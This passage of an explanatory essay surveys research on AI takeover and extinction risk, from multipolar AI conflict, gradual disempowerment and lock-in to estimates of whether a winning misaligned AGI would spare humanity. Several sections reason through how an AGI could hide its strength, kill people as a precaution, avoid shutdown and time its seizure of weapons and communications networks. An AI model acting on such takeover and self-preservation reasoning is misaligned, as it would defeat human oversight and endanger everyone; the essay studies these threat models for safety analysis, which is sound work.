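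Having more AIs also makes more wars possible, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of one. In the most hopeful row of the table, a single AI would be safer only if the chance of a war that kills everyone exceeded about 85%. In the row below it, ten AIs are more dangerous than one even if they never fight.

### Law among AIs

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argued that we should worry less about the values of AIs and more about their law. He compared a future full of vastly superior robots to a foreign country in which we plan to retire. A retiree needs the locals to respect her property, not to share her tastes. If robots keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves, he argued, they will need the law that protects us, and our savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" in their world.

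The LessWrong post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that AIs that wanted us to be happy would be far better than AIs that merely traded with us. That is surely true, but it doesn't help anyone who already faces AIs with other values. A more serious problem for them is that AIs might not need our kind of law. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture abstract from the University of Oxford, traces the value of law to human weaknesses: people can process only so much information, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those weaknesses have less reason to value law.

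Even AIs that want law could write one that leaves us out. Suppose ten equally strong AIs own 95% of the world's resources and humans own the other 5%. If the AIs seize our share, each one's holding rises from 9.5% to 10%. An AI might still refuse to join in, for fear of being robbed next. If being robbed would mean losing everything, it should refuse whenever the seizure raises that risk by more than 5 percentage points. But the AIs could agree that only agents able to open their code for inspection can own property. That rule would exclude humans while protecting each AI from the others, so the seizure would set no dangerous precedent. Similarly, European settlers in North America had elaborate property law among themselves while they took land from the people already living there.

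To stay inside the bargain, humans would need to ensure that the AIs would lose something by making such an exception. One way is to mix human and AI property so closely that cancelling human claims would make the AIs' own claims less secure, for example if people owned shares in the companies that supply every AI with chips. Humans would also need some way to prove that they will keep agreements, perhaps through AI representatives that the other AIs can inspect. It would help if at least one strong AI stood to lose something valuable when the others excluded humans. As a commenter on Hanson's post pointed out, the law would also have to prevent any one party from gathering enough power to ignore it.

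### How AIs could still fight each other

War wastes resources, so AIs have the same reason as states to bargain instead, and they might be better at it than states are. An AI that wants to prove its strength without exposing its weak points could let a copy of its rival examine a copy of itself, with the copies reporting back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* also describes a "value handshake", in which two AIs keep a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

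These methods might arrive too late. AIs could learn to shut down power grids years before they learn to read each other's minds or design trustworthy successors. During that time, they could still hide their strength and break promises, and their weapons would be more dangerous. Building a more transparent successor might also take months, during which a rival building weapons could pull ahead. Clifton adds that some AIs may be so complex that the only way to predict how willing they are to fight is to run simulations that take a lot of computing power.

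Perfect honesty wouldn't be enough either, because two AIs can bind themselves to demands that don't fit together. Suppose Alice and Bob, both AIs, are dividing 100 units of computing power. Each must commit in advance to demand either 60 or 40, without knowing what the other has chosen. If both demand 40, they split the remainder. If both demand 60, they fight. Their payoffs, with Alice's first, are:

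| | Bob demands 60 | Bob demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands 60** | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
| **Alice demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If Alice thinks Bob is 80% likely to be modest, demanding 60 gets her an average of 50 and demanding 40 gets her an average of 48, so she demands 60. If Bob thinks the same about her, he also demands 60, and each ends up with 10. Both reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief about the other that they couldn't check in time.

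*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, describes a more flexible version of this situation, in which AIs commit to programs that can respond to each other's programs. For example, Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Before the two programs meet, each AI can bind itself to part of a program, hand the decision to a successor, spend longer thinking, or stop listening to the other. If Bob knows that Alice can't see his threats, he gains nothing by committing to them early, although he might stop listening too. The model doesn't assume that the two will reach a Nash equilibrium, because their beliefs about each other may be wrong.

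Both Clifton and the 2026 essay suggest backup rules, such as a second round of bargaining if the demands clash. In the example, suppose a backup rule gave each side 45 after a clash instead of 10. Demanding 60 would then be the better choice whatever the other side did, so both would get 45, which is worse than the 50 they could have had but much better than war. A reader of the 2026 essay proposed milder punishments instead. If each side insists on 51% and destroys a little of the other's share for every point its own share falls short, both end up with 47%, so a small disagreement doesn't have to be disastrous.

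The 2026 model assumes that AIs make only believable commitments and have no private information, so it probably makes bargaining look easier than it would be. Better commitments might not help at first, since Clifton notes that an AI whose threats had become more believable might make more of them. Training could also produce AIs that like to see others lose. If developers keep whichever AI beats its opponent by the most, they will choose an AI that wins 7 to 6 over one that loses 9 to 10, even though the winner earned less.

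For humans, the worst feature of such a war may be how little it harms the AIs. Two AIs fighting over solar farms might each lose 2% of their hardware, while the smoke ruins harvests around the world. They would have no reason to count the ruined harvests as a loss unless one of them cared about or needed people. Bargaining theory predicts that the AIs will try to avoid what they consider waste, which might not include human deaths.

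### Preventive war between governments

Human governments might fight over AI before any AGI does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what happens if the United States seems about to acquire AI far more powerful than anyone else's. Other countries might fear that this would give the US a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way on everything indefinitely. A government that expected the US to use this advantage to end its country's independence might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

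Such an attack makes sense only if the government is confident of several things. Suppose it gives a 50% chance to each of three claims: that such an advantage is possible, that the US will get it if it is, and that the US would then use it to destroy other states. The chance of disaster is 12.5%. If losing its independence would be a loss of 1,000 units and a successful preventive war a loss of 200, the government stays at peace. If new AI systems made it certain of the first two claims, the chance of disaster would rise to 50% and it would attack. To restore peace, the US would have to lower the government's estimate of the third claim's probability from 50% to below 20%.

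Patell and Guest discuss how the US might do this. It could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AIs, or take steps that make an attack on other states nearly impossible. They see two main difficulties. A penalty that seems large today might be trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and powerful. And a sincere promise doesn't bind the next government, or even the same people once they have that much power.

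They also doubt that the advantage is technically possible, because the US would need to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. Even without a war, a frightened government might skip safety checks to catch up, which could lead to a misaligned AGI sooner. A war that destroyed chip factories might delay AGI by years, but it would do terrible harm.

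### Losing control without a fight

Humans could also lose their power while every AI obeyed its owner and every government kept the peace. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
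3. As AI takes over the work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. AIs are better than people at pursuing whatever a system rewards, including things that harm us.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. A company can use its profits to change the law and then use the law to increase its profits.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or affect what happens, and might be unable even to keep themselves alive.

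The argument depends mostly on the role of human work. A government that lives on income tax needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil money, which tend to listen less to their citizens because they depend on them less. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes and machines staffed the police and army, any government could depend on its citizens as little as those states do. Work also gives people influence over the economy. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, and their wages are the main reason companies make what people want to buy.

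Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to correct another would only move the problem. For example, if governments taxed AI companies and gave the money to everyone, citizens who used to fund the government would instead live on its payments, which would shift power from citizens to the government.

They distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably but no longer decide much. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can become absolute even while average income rises. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold and the human share of income falls from 100% to 5%. People are then five times richer on average. But if the energy supply grows only tenfold, and everybody, human or AI, spends the same fraction of income on energy, people can buy only 5% of it, half as much as before. They might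 struggle to heat their homes even though they have plenty of films and cheap medical advice.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. But millions of unemployed people might vote to tax or ban AI while their votes still counted, or riots might stop the construction of data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments to resist such measures because their rivals would benefit, but this resistance might not always succeed.

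Another objection is that people could own the machines. An obedient AI that runs a company should use its profits for the shareholders, even if no human works there. This would protect shareholders as long as courts and governments enforced their rights. It would do little for people who own no shares, unless the law gave them some. A government that doesn't need its people also won't necessarily mistreat them. Norway, for example, remained a democracy after it found oil. But it already had strong democratic institutions, and it still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs none of its people.

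### Selection for expansion

A more pessimistic argument, known as *substrate-needs convergence*, depends even less on AIs' initial goals. AIs and their factories would have to maintain, repair and replace their own parts. Some versions would spread faster than others, whether or not anyone intended it, and would make up a growing share of the total. Hardware also does best in conditions that don't suit people. For example, oxygen and moisture corrode metal, but people need both. According to this argument, the machines would reshape the Earth to suit themselves over a long time, and no control system could track every small change in that direction.

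Selection could overwhelm good intentions. Suppose 99% of AIs are content to grow by 1% a year, while the other 1% grow by 10%. The faster-growing AIs would own half of everything after about 54 years and 98% after a century. Yudkowsky feared something like this in any future with many independent powers. He expected them to waste resources on weapons and race to grab what was left, so he wanted some worldwide rule to prevent it.

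By the same calculation, such a rule could work if the contented AIs confiscated about 8% of the expanding AIs' property every year. Both groups would then grow at the same rate, and the expanding ones would never get beyond 1%. Selection is therefore powerful only if nobody enforces limits. It also needs inherited changes. Living things can't avoid these, but a computer can check a copy against the original and reject it if a single digit differs. The argument's defenders would reply that no check catches everything, such as wear in the hardware and unexpected effects on the surroundings. That may be true, but a few unnoticed changes wouldn't necessarily make the planet unlivable. Showing that they would requires an estimate of how fast harmful changes accumulate compared with how fast AIs or humans can correct them.

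### Critch's estimate

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, estimated a chance of about 50% that interactions among individually "safe" AGIs will cause human extinction. By "safe" he meant that each AGI obeys its creators and users. He put the chance of extinction caused by a single out-of-control AI at 15–25%. He expected AGI within ten years and thought that humanity probably wouldn't die out immediately. He expected people to gradually lose control of the world economy and die some years later from some combination of pollution, exhausted resources and armed conflict.

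His reasoning comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories of human extinction in which no single person or machine is to blame. In one, fully automated companies trade with each other until they can supply all their own materials, machines and power, and no longer need the rest of the economy. Competition pushes each company to produce as much as possible, and any company that slowed down to protect people would lose business to the others.

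This could happen even if every AI obeyed its owners. Suppose 100 companies each gain 1 unit by polluting, and each company's pollution does 5 units of damage, spread evenly over the owners of all 100. Each group of owners loses only 0.05 from its own company's pollution, so it tells its AI to pollute. When all of them do this, each group gains 1 and loses 5.

But governments have solved similar problems before. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although each country could have saved money by continuing to use them. Owners could also ask their AIs to design and monitor an agreement to limit pollution. This depends on AIs being as good at negotiation as at production, and on people asking while they still have the power to act. For Critch's story to come true, people would have to keep failing to agree on limits even as the damage becomes obvious.

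His numbers are reasonably consistent. He put humanity's overall chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%, and at under 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. Both can be true only if the chance of adequate regulation is at least about 11%, which is compatible with his description of that chance as small. But he offered no calculation behind the 50%, so it is better to treat it as one well-informed person's guess. It is still useful to know that he, after years of thinking about this, considers obedient AIs a bigger threat than a rebellious one.

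### Which paths people could reverse

These paths differ in how long they would take and in when it would be too late to turn back. The speeds below are rough guesses:

| Path | Speed | When it becomes hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| One AI overtakes the rest | Days to months | When its attack is ready before anyone's defence |
| War between AIs | Hours to years | When it destroys what people need to live |
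| Preventive war between governments | Hours to years | Survivors could rebuild, unless the war killed too many |
| Gradual disempowerment | Years to decades | When people can no longer run or defend anything without AI |
| Selection for expansion | Decades or longer | When expanding AIs outgrow those that enforce limits |

A slow path gives people more chances to change course, but doing so can get harder with each year of delay. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that AI will soon replace. A hospital that handed diagnosis to an AI last year can switch it off and call the doctors back, but it couldn't do that after thirty years in which nobody trained as a doctor. Voters might also see little reason to act, since their incomes could still be rising when they lost the ability to reverse the change.

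## Whether humans would survive under an AGI that had won

Suppose the contested period is over and a misaligned AGI, or several acting together, holds effectively all the power on Earth. People can't switch it off or seriously damage it, and machines do every job better than people can, so deterrence and trade no longer protect humans. Their survival depends on whether the winner's goals favor keeping them alive. Much the same would be true if people had lost their power slowly and without a fight.

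### Why an indifferent AGI would kill

*But why would the AI kill us?*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the simplest case, an AGI that doesn't care about humans at all. Such an AGI could use plants, animals and people as fuel to think faster or launch spacecraft sooner. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors to capture all the light, the Earth would freeze even if the AGI never attacked anyone.

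Soares argued that an AGI would harvest the Earth even though space contains vastly more energy, because it could do both. It would do so as long as the harvest yielded more energy than it used up. He and Yudkowsky compare this to our treatment of chimpanzees in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humans have plenty of other land but still clear the chimpanzees' forests, because they can have both.

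The Earth would also be the first place the AGI could use. In another part of the supplement, *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the AGI might boil away the oceans to cool its computers. It would have reason to hurry, because the universe's expansion keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

Soares also expected an indifferent AGI to kill people as a precaution, since they might build a rival superintelligence. He thought killing everyone would be easier than watching for every secret attempt, especially if people tried to evade surveillance.

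Soares also did not expect humans to survive by being useful, because an AGI could eventually turn human bodies into better workers. The horses that survived after machines replaced them did so mainly because some people like horses, and he concluded that humans would need an AGI that likes humans.

### The price of sparing people

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that Soares hadn't estimated how much the AGI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it would eventually have. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, reached a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*.

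For an AGI, the main disadvantage of keeping humans alive would be delay. Building factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping people alive through the expansion might slow it down by a month, or at most about a year. The AGI would then have billions of years to use whatever it collected. Keeping people alive would also take very little energy. The Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly two quadrillionths of the Sun's output.

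Christiano argued that keeping humans alive would take so small a share of an AGI's resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income, or about $100 a year for the whole world, on many things, including the environment and gods that the people paying are fairly sure don't exist. An AGI would also have less reason to kill humans as a precaution as it grew stronger. Another commenter pointed out that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using little more than the resources needed to feed the humans.

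In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that an AGI wouldn't automatically leave Earth its sunlight just because doing so would take a tiny fraction of its income. In his comparison, the billionaire Bernard Arnault won't send you $77, though that is the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune.

The comparison with Arnault is a little unfair, because he would need about $620 billion to send $77 to everyone on Earth, whereas an AGI would have only one humanity to save. But an AGI could also preserve other things with few resources, and it would need some reason to choose us. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a pile of forty-one stones, which almost anybody could keep at home but almost nobody does.

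Whether a small preference is enough also depends on how the AGI weighs it. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AGI for which one human death is as bad as losing a thousandth of a star. It would give up 8 million stars to avoid killing everyone. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. If each has 100 billion stars, a trillionth of the total is 400 million stars, so this AGI would kill everyone to avoid a delay that made it lose a trillionth of those stars. An AGI willing to give up a fixed billionth of everything it owned for human survival would let people live. So Christiano's argument works best if the AGI's concern for people grows with its wealth.

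### Caring about people as they are

Soares thought that making an AGI care about us even slightly would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he connected human kindness to the conditions of human society. People are fairly good at spotting those who only pretend to care about them, so caring sincerely is an advantage. An AGI might develop in conditions where sincere care gives it no advantage.

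Yudkowsky has listed about ten such conditions. Christiano summarised the list in a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He took Yudkowsky's reasoning to suggest that intelligent aliens might have a 5% chance of being nice and trained AIs almost none. Christiano thought a long list made kindness in other minds more likely, because if ten unrelated things helped to make humans kind, other minds probably have a few such influences of their own. AIs, for example, learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and their developers reward them for seeming kind.

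Humans are also the only minds of this sort anyone has been able to examine, and they care at least a little about weaker creatures. Christiano could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that an AI would care a little to 50%, but not to 10%. He is right that a single example is a reason not to be nearly certain that AIs would be indifferent. But it is only one example, and an AI might learn to seem kind without being kind.

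A small preference might also be for something other than humans as they are. People who love nature might still want to get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AGI that wanted to preserve humanity might want to edit us too. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine other ways in which slight caring could go wrong:

- It grants everyone's wishes without safeguards, and somebody wishes for the end of humanity.
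- It governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms.

They offer these as examples, not predictions, and expect that an AGI wouldn't care at all.

Christiano replied that someone who wants to help weaker creatures, and sees that they hate the help, usually tries something else. An AGI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human values to learn that people don't want to die. Another participant expected this sort of respect to disappear once the AGI had thought about it for long enough, because it might see no reason to favour existing creatures over better ones it could create. But an AGI that cared about existing people could foresee this change and refuse it, just as Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people.

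The discussion made Soares somewhat more willing to believe that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive but warp them. He had already said that he wasn't confident humanity would have no future, and that it might get a small one in an alien zoo.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as survival. Soares wouldn't count an AGI's improved imitation of humanity. *Humble Superintelligence*, an essay from January 2026, is more open to AI as our successor. It accepts a significant chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction but rejects near-certainty, partly because the AI itself might preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity. That might make extinction less tragic, but it wouldn't help anyone alive today.

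### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt tried to quantify this. He assumed that misaligned AIs had seized effectively all power by some means other than deals with humans that the AIs largely honoured. He defined "extinction" as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He counted changing someone's mind beyond recognition without their consent as death, but not copying it into a computer with their consent.

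His figures for the three main causes are:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, under the same condition |

The figure for industrial expansion starts with a guess that the AIs are 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The motive could come from their training, or from aliens who cared about us and offered the AIs something in exchange for our survival. Greenblatt includes *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can't communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict that the other will do the same.

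He then guesses that a small motive has a 20% chance of being too weak. One reason is that the AI might be impatient. If it values everything 5% less for each year of waiting, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4% of the total value, which is about four million times the one-billionth of total value that a patient AI might lose. However, impatient AIs also have less reason to take over. An AI might also never get round to such a tiny priority.

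Competition between AIs is another reason humans might die. Suppose two AIs each double their factories every ten days. If one stops for ten days to move people to safety, it ends up with a third of the factories instead of half. It would have to care about people a great deal to accept this, unless its rival agreed to stop too. Christiano considers this sort of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

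With these two guesses, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough is $0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, with more than a thousandth of their motivation directed at keeping people alive. He therefore lowers the chance that the motive isn't enough from 20% to 15%, which raises the result to about 72%. Because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, he ends up with about a 75% chance that expansion doesn't kill a large fraction of humanity. Of the remaining 25 percentage points, he assigns 15 to extinction.

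Adding the three extinction figures gives 24%. The exact total is slightly lower because the 5% applies only if expansion hasn't killed everyone, but Greenblatt rounds it to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 points and brings expected deaths to about 50% of humanity. That is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean half of humanity would probably die. Many cases might be closer to the extremes, since people who saw the oceans warming would fight back, and AIs that had to defeat them might not stop after killing only some of them.

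Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and nobody has measured any of the inputs. Physics gives some support to the claim that sparing people would take few resources, but the 85%, 20% and 30% are guesses, and so are the figures for the other two causes. His estimates have also changed. In an earlier comment he gave a 50% chance that misaligned AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill everybody. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%.

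The estimate depends most on the 85%. The reader who imagined trading lives for stars thought it should be 10–15% at most. He allowed about 1% for caring that came from training, 1% for trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment, and 5–10% for trade with aliens. He argued that developers who were good enough at alignment to make an AI really care about people would probably have prevented the takeover. Greenblatt accepts that AIs with total power and no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone. If both are right, this one change raises the chance of extinction after a takeover to at least 85%, more than triple the original estimate.

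### How a bad order could last

If the AGI lets people live, their descendants might hope that its rule will eventually collapse, as human empires have. Hitler's Reich, which he wanted to last a thousand years, fell after twelve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman studied why governments fall and argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could remove the usual causes.

A regime's ideology can change when its ruler dies. Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AGIs don't age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassination. The absence of aging might matter less than it seems, though. An unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

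Rebellion is harder for a government to survive, and it often succeeds because soldiers or police join it or stand aside. A government that replaced them with loyal AGIs would no longer have this weakness. If it also controlled most of the economy, it could build enough AGIs to watch everyone and stop anybody from making powerful weapons or a rival AGI. The rest of the population would then be unable to threaten the government, even if they hated it.

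Values can also drift, even if nobody rebels. Checking copies against the original won't always prevent this, because an AGI learns, and learning might gradually change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest checking important decisions with a fresh copy of the original system, or taking a majority vote among several copies with slightly different experiences. If each copy makes a mistake 1% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million decisions. This works only if the mistakes are independent. If every copy would reach the same wrong conclusion, voting won't help, and a cautious regime might have to ban whole areas of thought.

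The last cause is attack from outside, as when the Spanish and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. A singleton would have no outside enemies unless it met aliens. It could survive most natural disasters by using energy sources that don't need sunlight and keeping copies of everything important around the planet.

Finnveden and colleagues were most confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because a government could achieve this by stopping all progress. They thought it was probably possible for a society to last a trillion years, unless aliens intervened. They were less sure that AGIs could keep the same goals. They argued only that such stability was possible and did not estimate how likely it was.

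They mostly had in mind AGIs that pursue the goals their makers intended. A misaligned AGI that had won would have a similar problem, because it would need its copies and successors to share its goals. If it solved that problem, it could use the same methods to protect its rule.

The AGI wouldn't have to secure its rule all at once. If its rule had a 1% chance of collapsing each century, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the AGI instead halved the risk every century, starting from 1%, its rule would have about a 98% chance of never collapsing, and people waiting for it to fall would have their best chance at the start.

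### Disempowerment as the default

Nesov expects humanity to lose power permanently but survive. He thinks people could live very well on the tiny share of resources they received, because a superintelligence that decided to keep them would have no reason to treat them badly. Farm animals suffer because people get something out of them, and the cheapest ways of getting it are cruel. Nesov argues that a mature superintelligence would get nothing out of humans, so it would have no such reason to be cruel.

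He admits that this requires at least a slight concern for human welfare. He compares it to our likely attitude towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't make large sacrifices for it, but they also wouldn't let it die out if saving it was safe and practically free. Language models might acquire a similar attitude from human writing or from partly successful attempts to align them. If the AIs also learn to keep their values from drifting, the attitude could last indefinitely.

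Nesov thinks human survival is most at risk during the transition, when AIs don't yet have an overwhelming advantage. He thinks early AGIs might delay superintelligence because they wouldn't know how to align it with their own interests either. That could leave people and AGIs in conflict for decades.

A commenter objected that this future depends on "a very fragile equilibrium". People would die out if the AIs valued them slightly less than other uses of the same resources, and would get a real share of power if the AIs valued them somewhat more.

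The range between these two outcomes may be wider than the objection suggests. If survival costs a billionth of the AIs' resources and a real share of power starts at 1%, an AI could value humanity ten million times more than the minimum and still leave it powerless. But an AI that doesn't care about humans at all is outside that range, and so is one whose concern for them is small, fixed and outweighed by the value of whole galaxies. The arrangement could last a long time, but it wouldn't be robust, because humans couldn't restore it if the AIs lost interest.

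Others pointed out that people have driven many species to extinction and treated indigenous peoples terribly. But people also spend money on saving endangered species, and a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be plenty to keep us alive.

The ways of saving humanity that would take an AGI the fewest resources might not save anyone now alive. In reply to a comment about impatient AIs, Nesov suggested that an AI could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He counts this as preserving the future of humanity, but it would be extinction by Greenblatt's definition, and most people would surely agree with Greenblatt.

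### Neglect, captivity and deliberate suffering

Survivors could be badly off because the AGI neglects them, confines them, or wants them to suffer. Neglect requires the least from the AGI, which might heat the planet or block the Sun without considering people at all. A few people might survive in shelters for a while, but humans would probably go extinct if the AGI were strong and still growing.

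An AGI would keep people captive only if it had at least some interest in them. It might keep them in a shelter after it had ruined the Earth's surface, or copy their minds into a computer, which would take up less room. It might leave people mostly alone, like the AGI that guards its archive, or it might control every detail of their lives. Such a world could be comfortable or dreadful. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AGI that puts digital copies of people in a simulated world and ignores them. The first few people to learn how to control the simulation rule as dictators until the stars burn out, and all the cruelty comes from humans.

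An AGI would deliberately make people suffer only if it had a particular reason to hurt them. Supporters of cryonics (freezing people's bodies or brains at death in the hope that future technology can revive them) have discussed a similar fear for years. Some worry about waking up in a terrible future, perhaps as exhibits in a theme park where a religious dictatorship tortures unbelievers.

One common reply is that an unFriendly AI would be indifferent to frozen people. Reviving someone to torture them would use resources, and anyone who just wanted victims could get them more easily. Frozen bodies also need regular deliveries of liquid nitrogen, so in a future of war and chaos they would most likely thaw long before anyone could revive them. These are good reasons to think that being revived and tortured is improbable.

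Other participants replied that a future society could mistreat the people it revived without hating them. Historians might want to interview them, or doctors might want experimental subjects and not mind if the first attempts left them with brain damage. Revived people might spend centuries acting out life in twenty-first-century America in a living museum. If they could choose to end such a life, they would be no worse off than if nobody had revived them. The futures to fear are therefore bad ones that they couldn't leave. If 20% of revivals led to a bad life and 10% of those allowed no way out, the chance of being trapped in one would be 2%.

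An AGI that had won might keep people alive to learn from them. Nesov's argument that it would have no use for humans applies best to a mature superintelligence. A younger AGI might want to study human behaviour, for example to predict what other civilisations are like, and it could make its subjects miserable without caring whether they suffered. As it learned more, it would have less reason to continue these studies, but also less reason to keep people alive.

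Training could also make an AGI cruel. One participant in the debate with Soares asked why an AGI that might pick up a trillionth part of human kindness wouldn't also pick up a trillionth part of the human pleasure in watching enemies suffer or in having power over others. He thought he might prefer an AGI that killed everyone. Christiano agreed that an AGI could care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and said he was arguing only against the confident claim that it wouldn't care at all. An AGI could also have both kind and cruel preferences, and nobody knows how it would balance them.

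An AGI might also have a strategic motive. Greenblatt mentions that it could threaten to harm people to get something from another power that cares about them, and that this could lead to outcomes worse than death. Aliens who cared about humans could therefore endanger them as well as help them. If the aliens would reward an AGI for keeping people alive, a ruthless AGI might try to get more by threatening to torture people. The threat would be pointless if the AGI knew that the aliens rewarded good treatment but never gave in to blackmail.

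## What existing AI systems and history show about the danger and its speed

An AGI with a motive to kill everyone would still need the physical means to reach eight billion people on every continent. People who expect quick destruction rarely discuss the means at length, although how quick it could be depends largely on them.

### What killing everyone would take

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on national security, published a study of three ways an AI might cause human extinction: nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by one of RAND's scientists, reports that none of the three could kill everyone by accident, and that each would be immensely challenging even for an AI that was trying.

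The difficulty is mostly one of numbers and distance. The study judged that a single nuclear winter would be unlikely to finish humanity off. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places, so an AI would have to go looking for them. Heating the planet beyond what people could adapt to would require industry on an enormous scale, running for years without anybody stopping it. In every case, the AI would need four things:

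- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved
- the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going once nobody was left to maintain its machines

RAND studied only extinction, and several of the scenarios it treats as failures to kill everyone would still be the worst event in history. They could also end the contest for control. Eight hundred thousand scattered survivors couldn't challenge an AGI that still had working factories, and it could take as long as it needed to kill them.

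The finding about accidents also applies best to a world in which people still run most industry. It doesn't cover the scenario Soares and Greenblatt fear, in which an AGI has already won and kills people as a side effect of its industrial expansion.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from two other permanent disasters, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and lasting disempowerment. They argue that extinction needs a separate argument because people live in many places and circumstances, and some would probably adapt. They set out a chain of steps, each of which needs its own evidence: a dangerous process begins, it has real effects, those effects reach a large scale, intervention fails, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, recovery fails, and the outcome becomes permanent.

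They were wise to give no probability, because the total depends heavily on the assumptions. To use made-up numbers, if each of the six steps in the chain independently had a 50% chance, the whole chain would have a 1.6% chance. But the steps aren't independent, since an AGI clever enough to defeat every attempt to intervene would probably also be good at preventing recovery. If the first step had a 50% chance and each later step had a 90% chance given the steps before it, the total would be about 30%.

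The history of other extinction threats offers little reassurance either. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, points out that the Earth has been through cataclysms that might wipe out humans if they happened now.

### Why an AGI might wait

RAND's last requirement, surviving without people, would slow an AGI down the most. People run the power stations, repair the lines and staff the factories that make computer chips. If everyone died at once, much of the electricity grid would probably fail within days or weeks. Dams and solar panels might keep some machines running for years, but the AGI could not replace the parts that broke.

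Suppose an AGI that killed everyone today could keep its machines running for three more years, and that robots able to replace people are ten years away. If it waits, humans have a 5% chance each year of switching it off, so it has about a 60% chance of lasting the ten years. If an independent future is worth 1,000 years of its present output, waiting is worth about 600 years of output and killing everyone now is worth three. The AGI would prefer to kill everyone now only if it were very impatient or very sure of being replaced. At a 50% yearly risk of shutdown, for example, waiting would be worth only about two years of output.

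An AGI that depends on human industry has a reason to postpone killing people, but not to postpone taking control. It might seize weapons and communications networks as soon as it could, then order power workers to keep working. This dependence therefore makes a period of disempowerment before extinction more likely. It protects only the people whose work the AGI needs and those who feed and house them.

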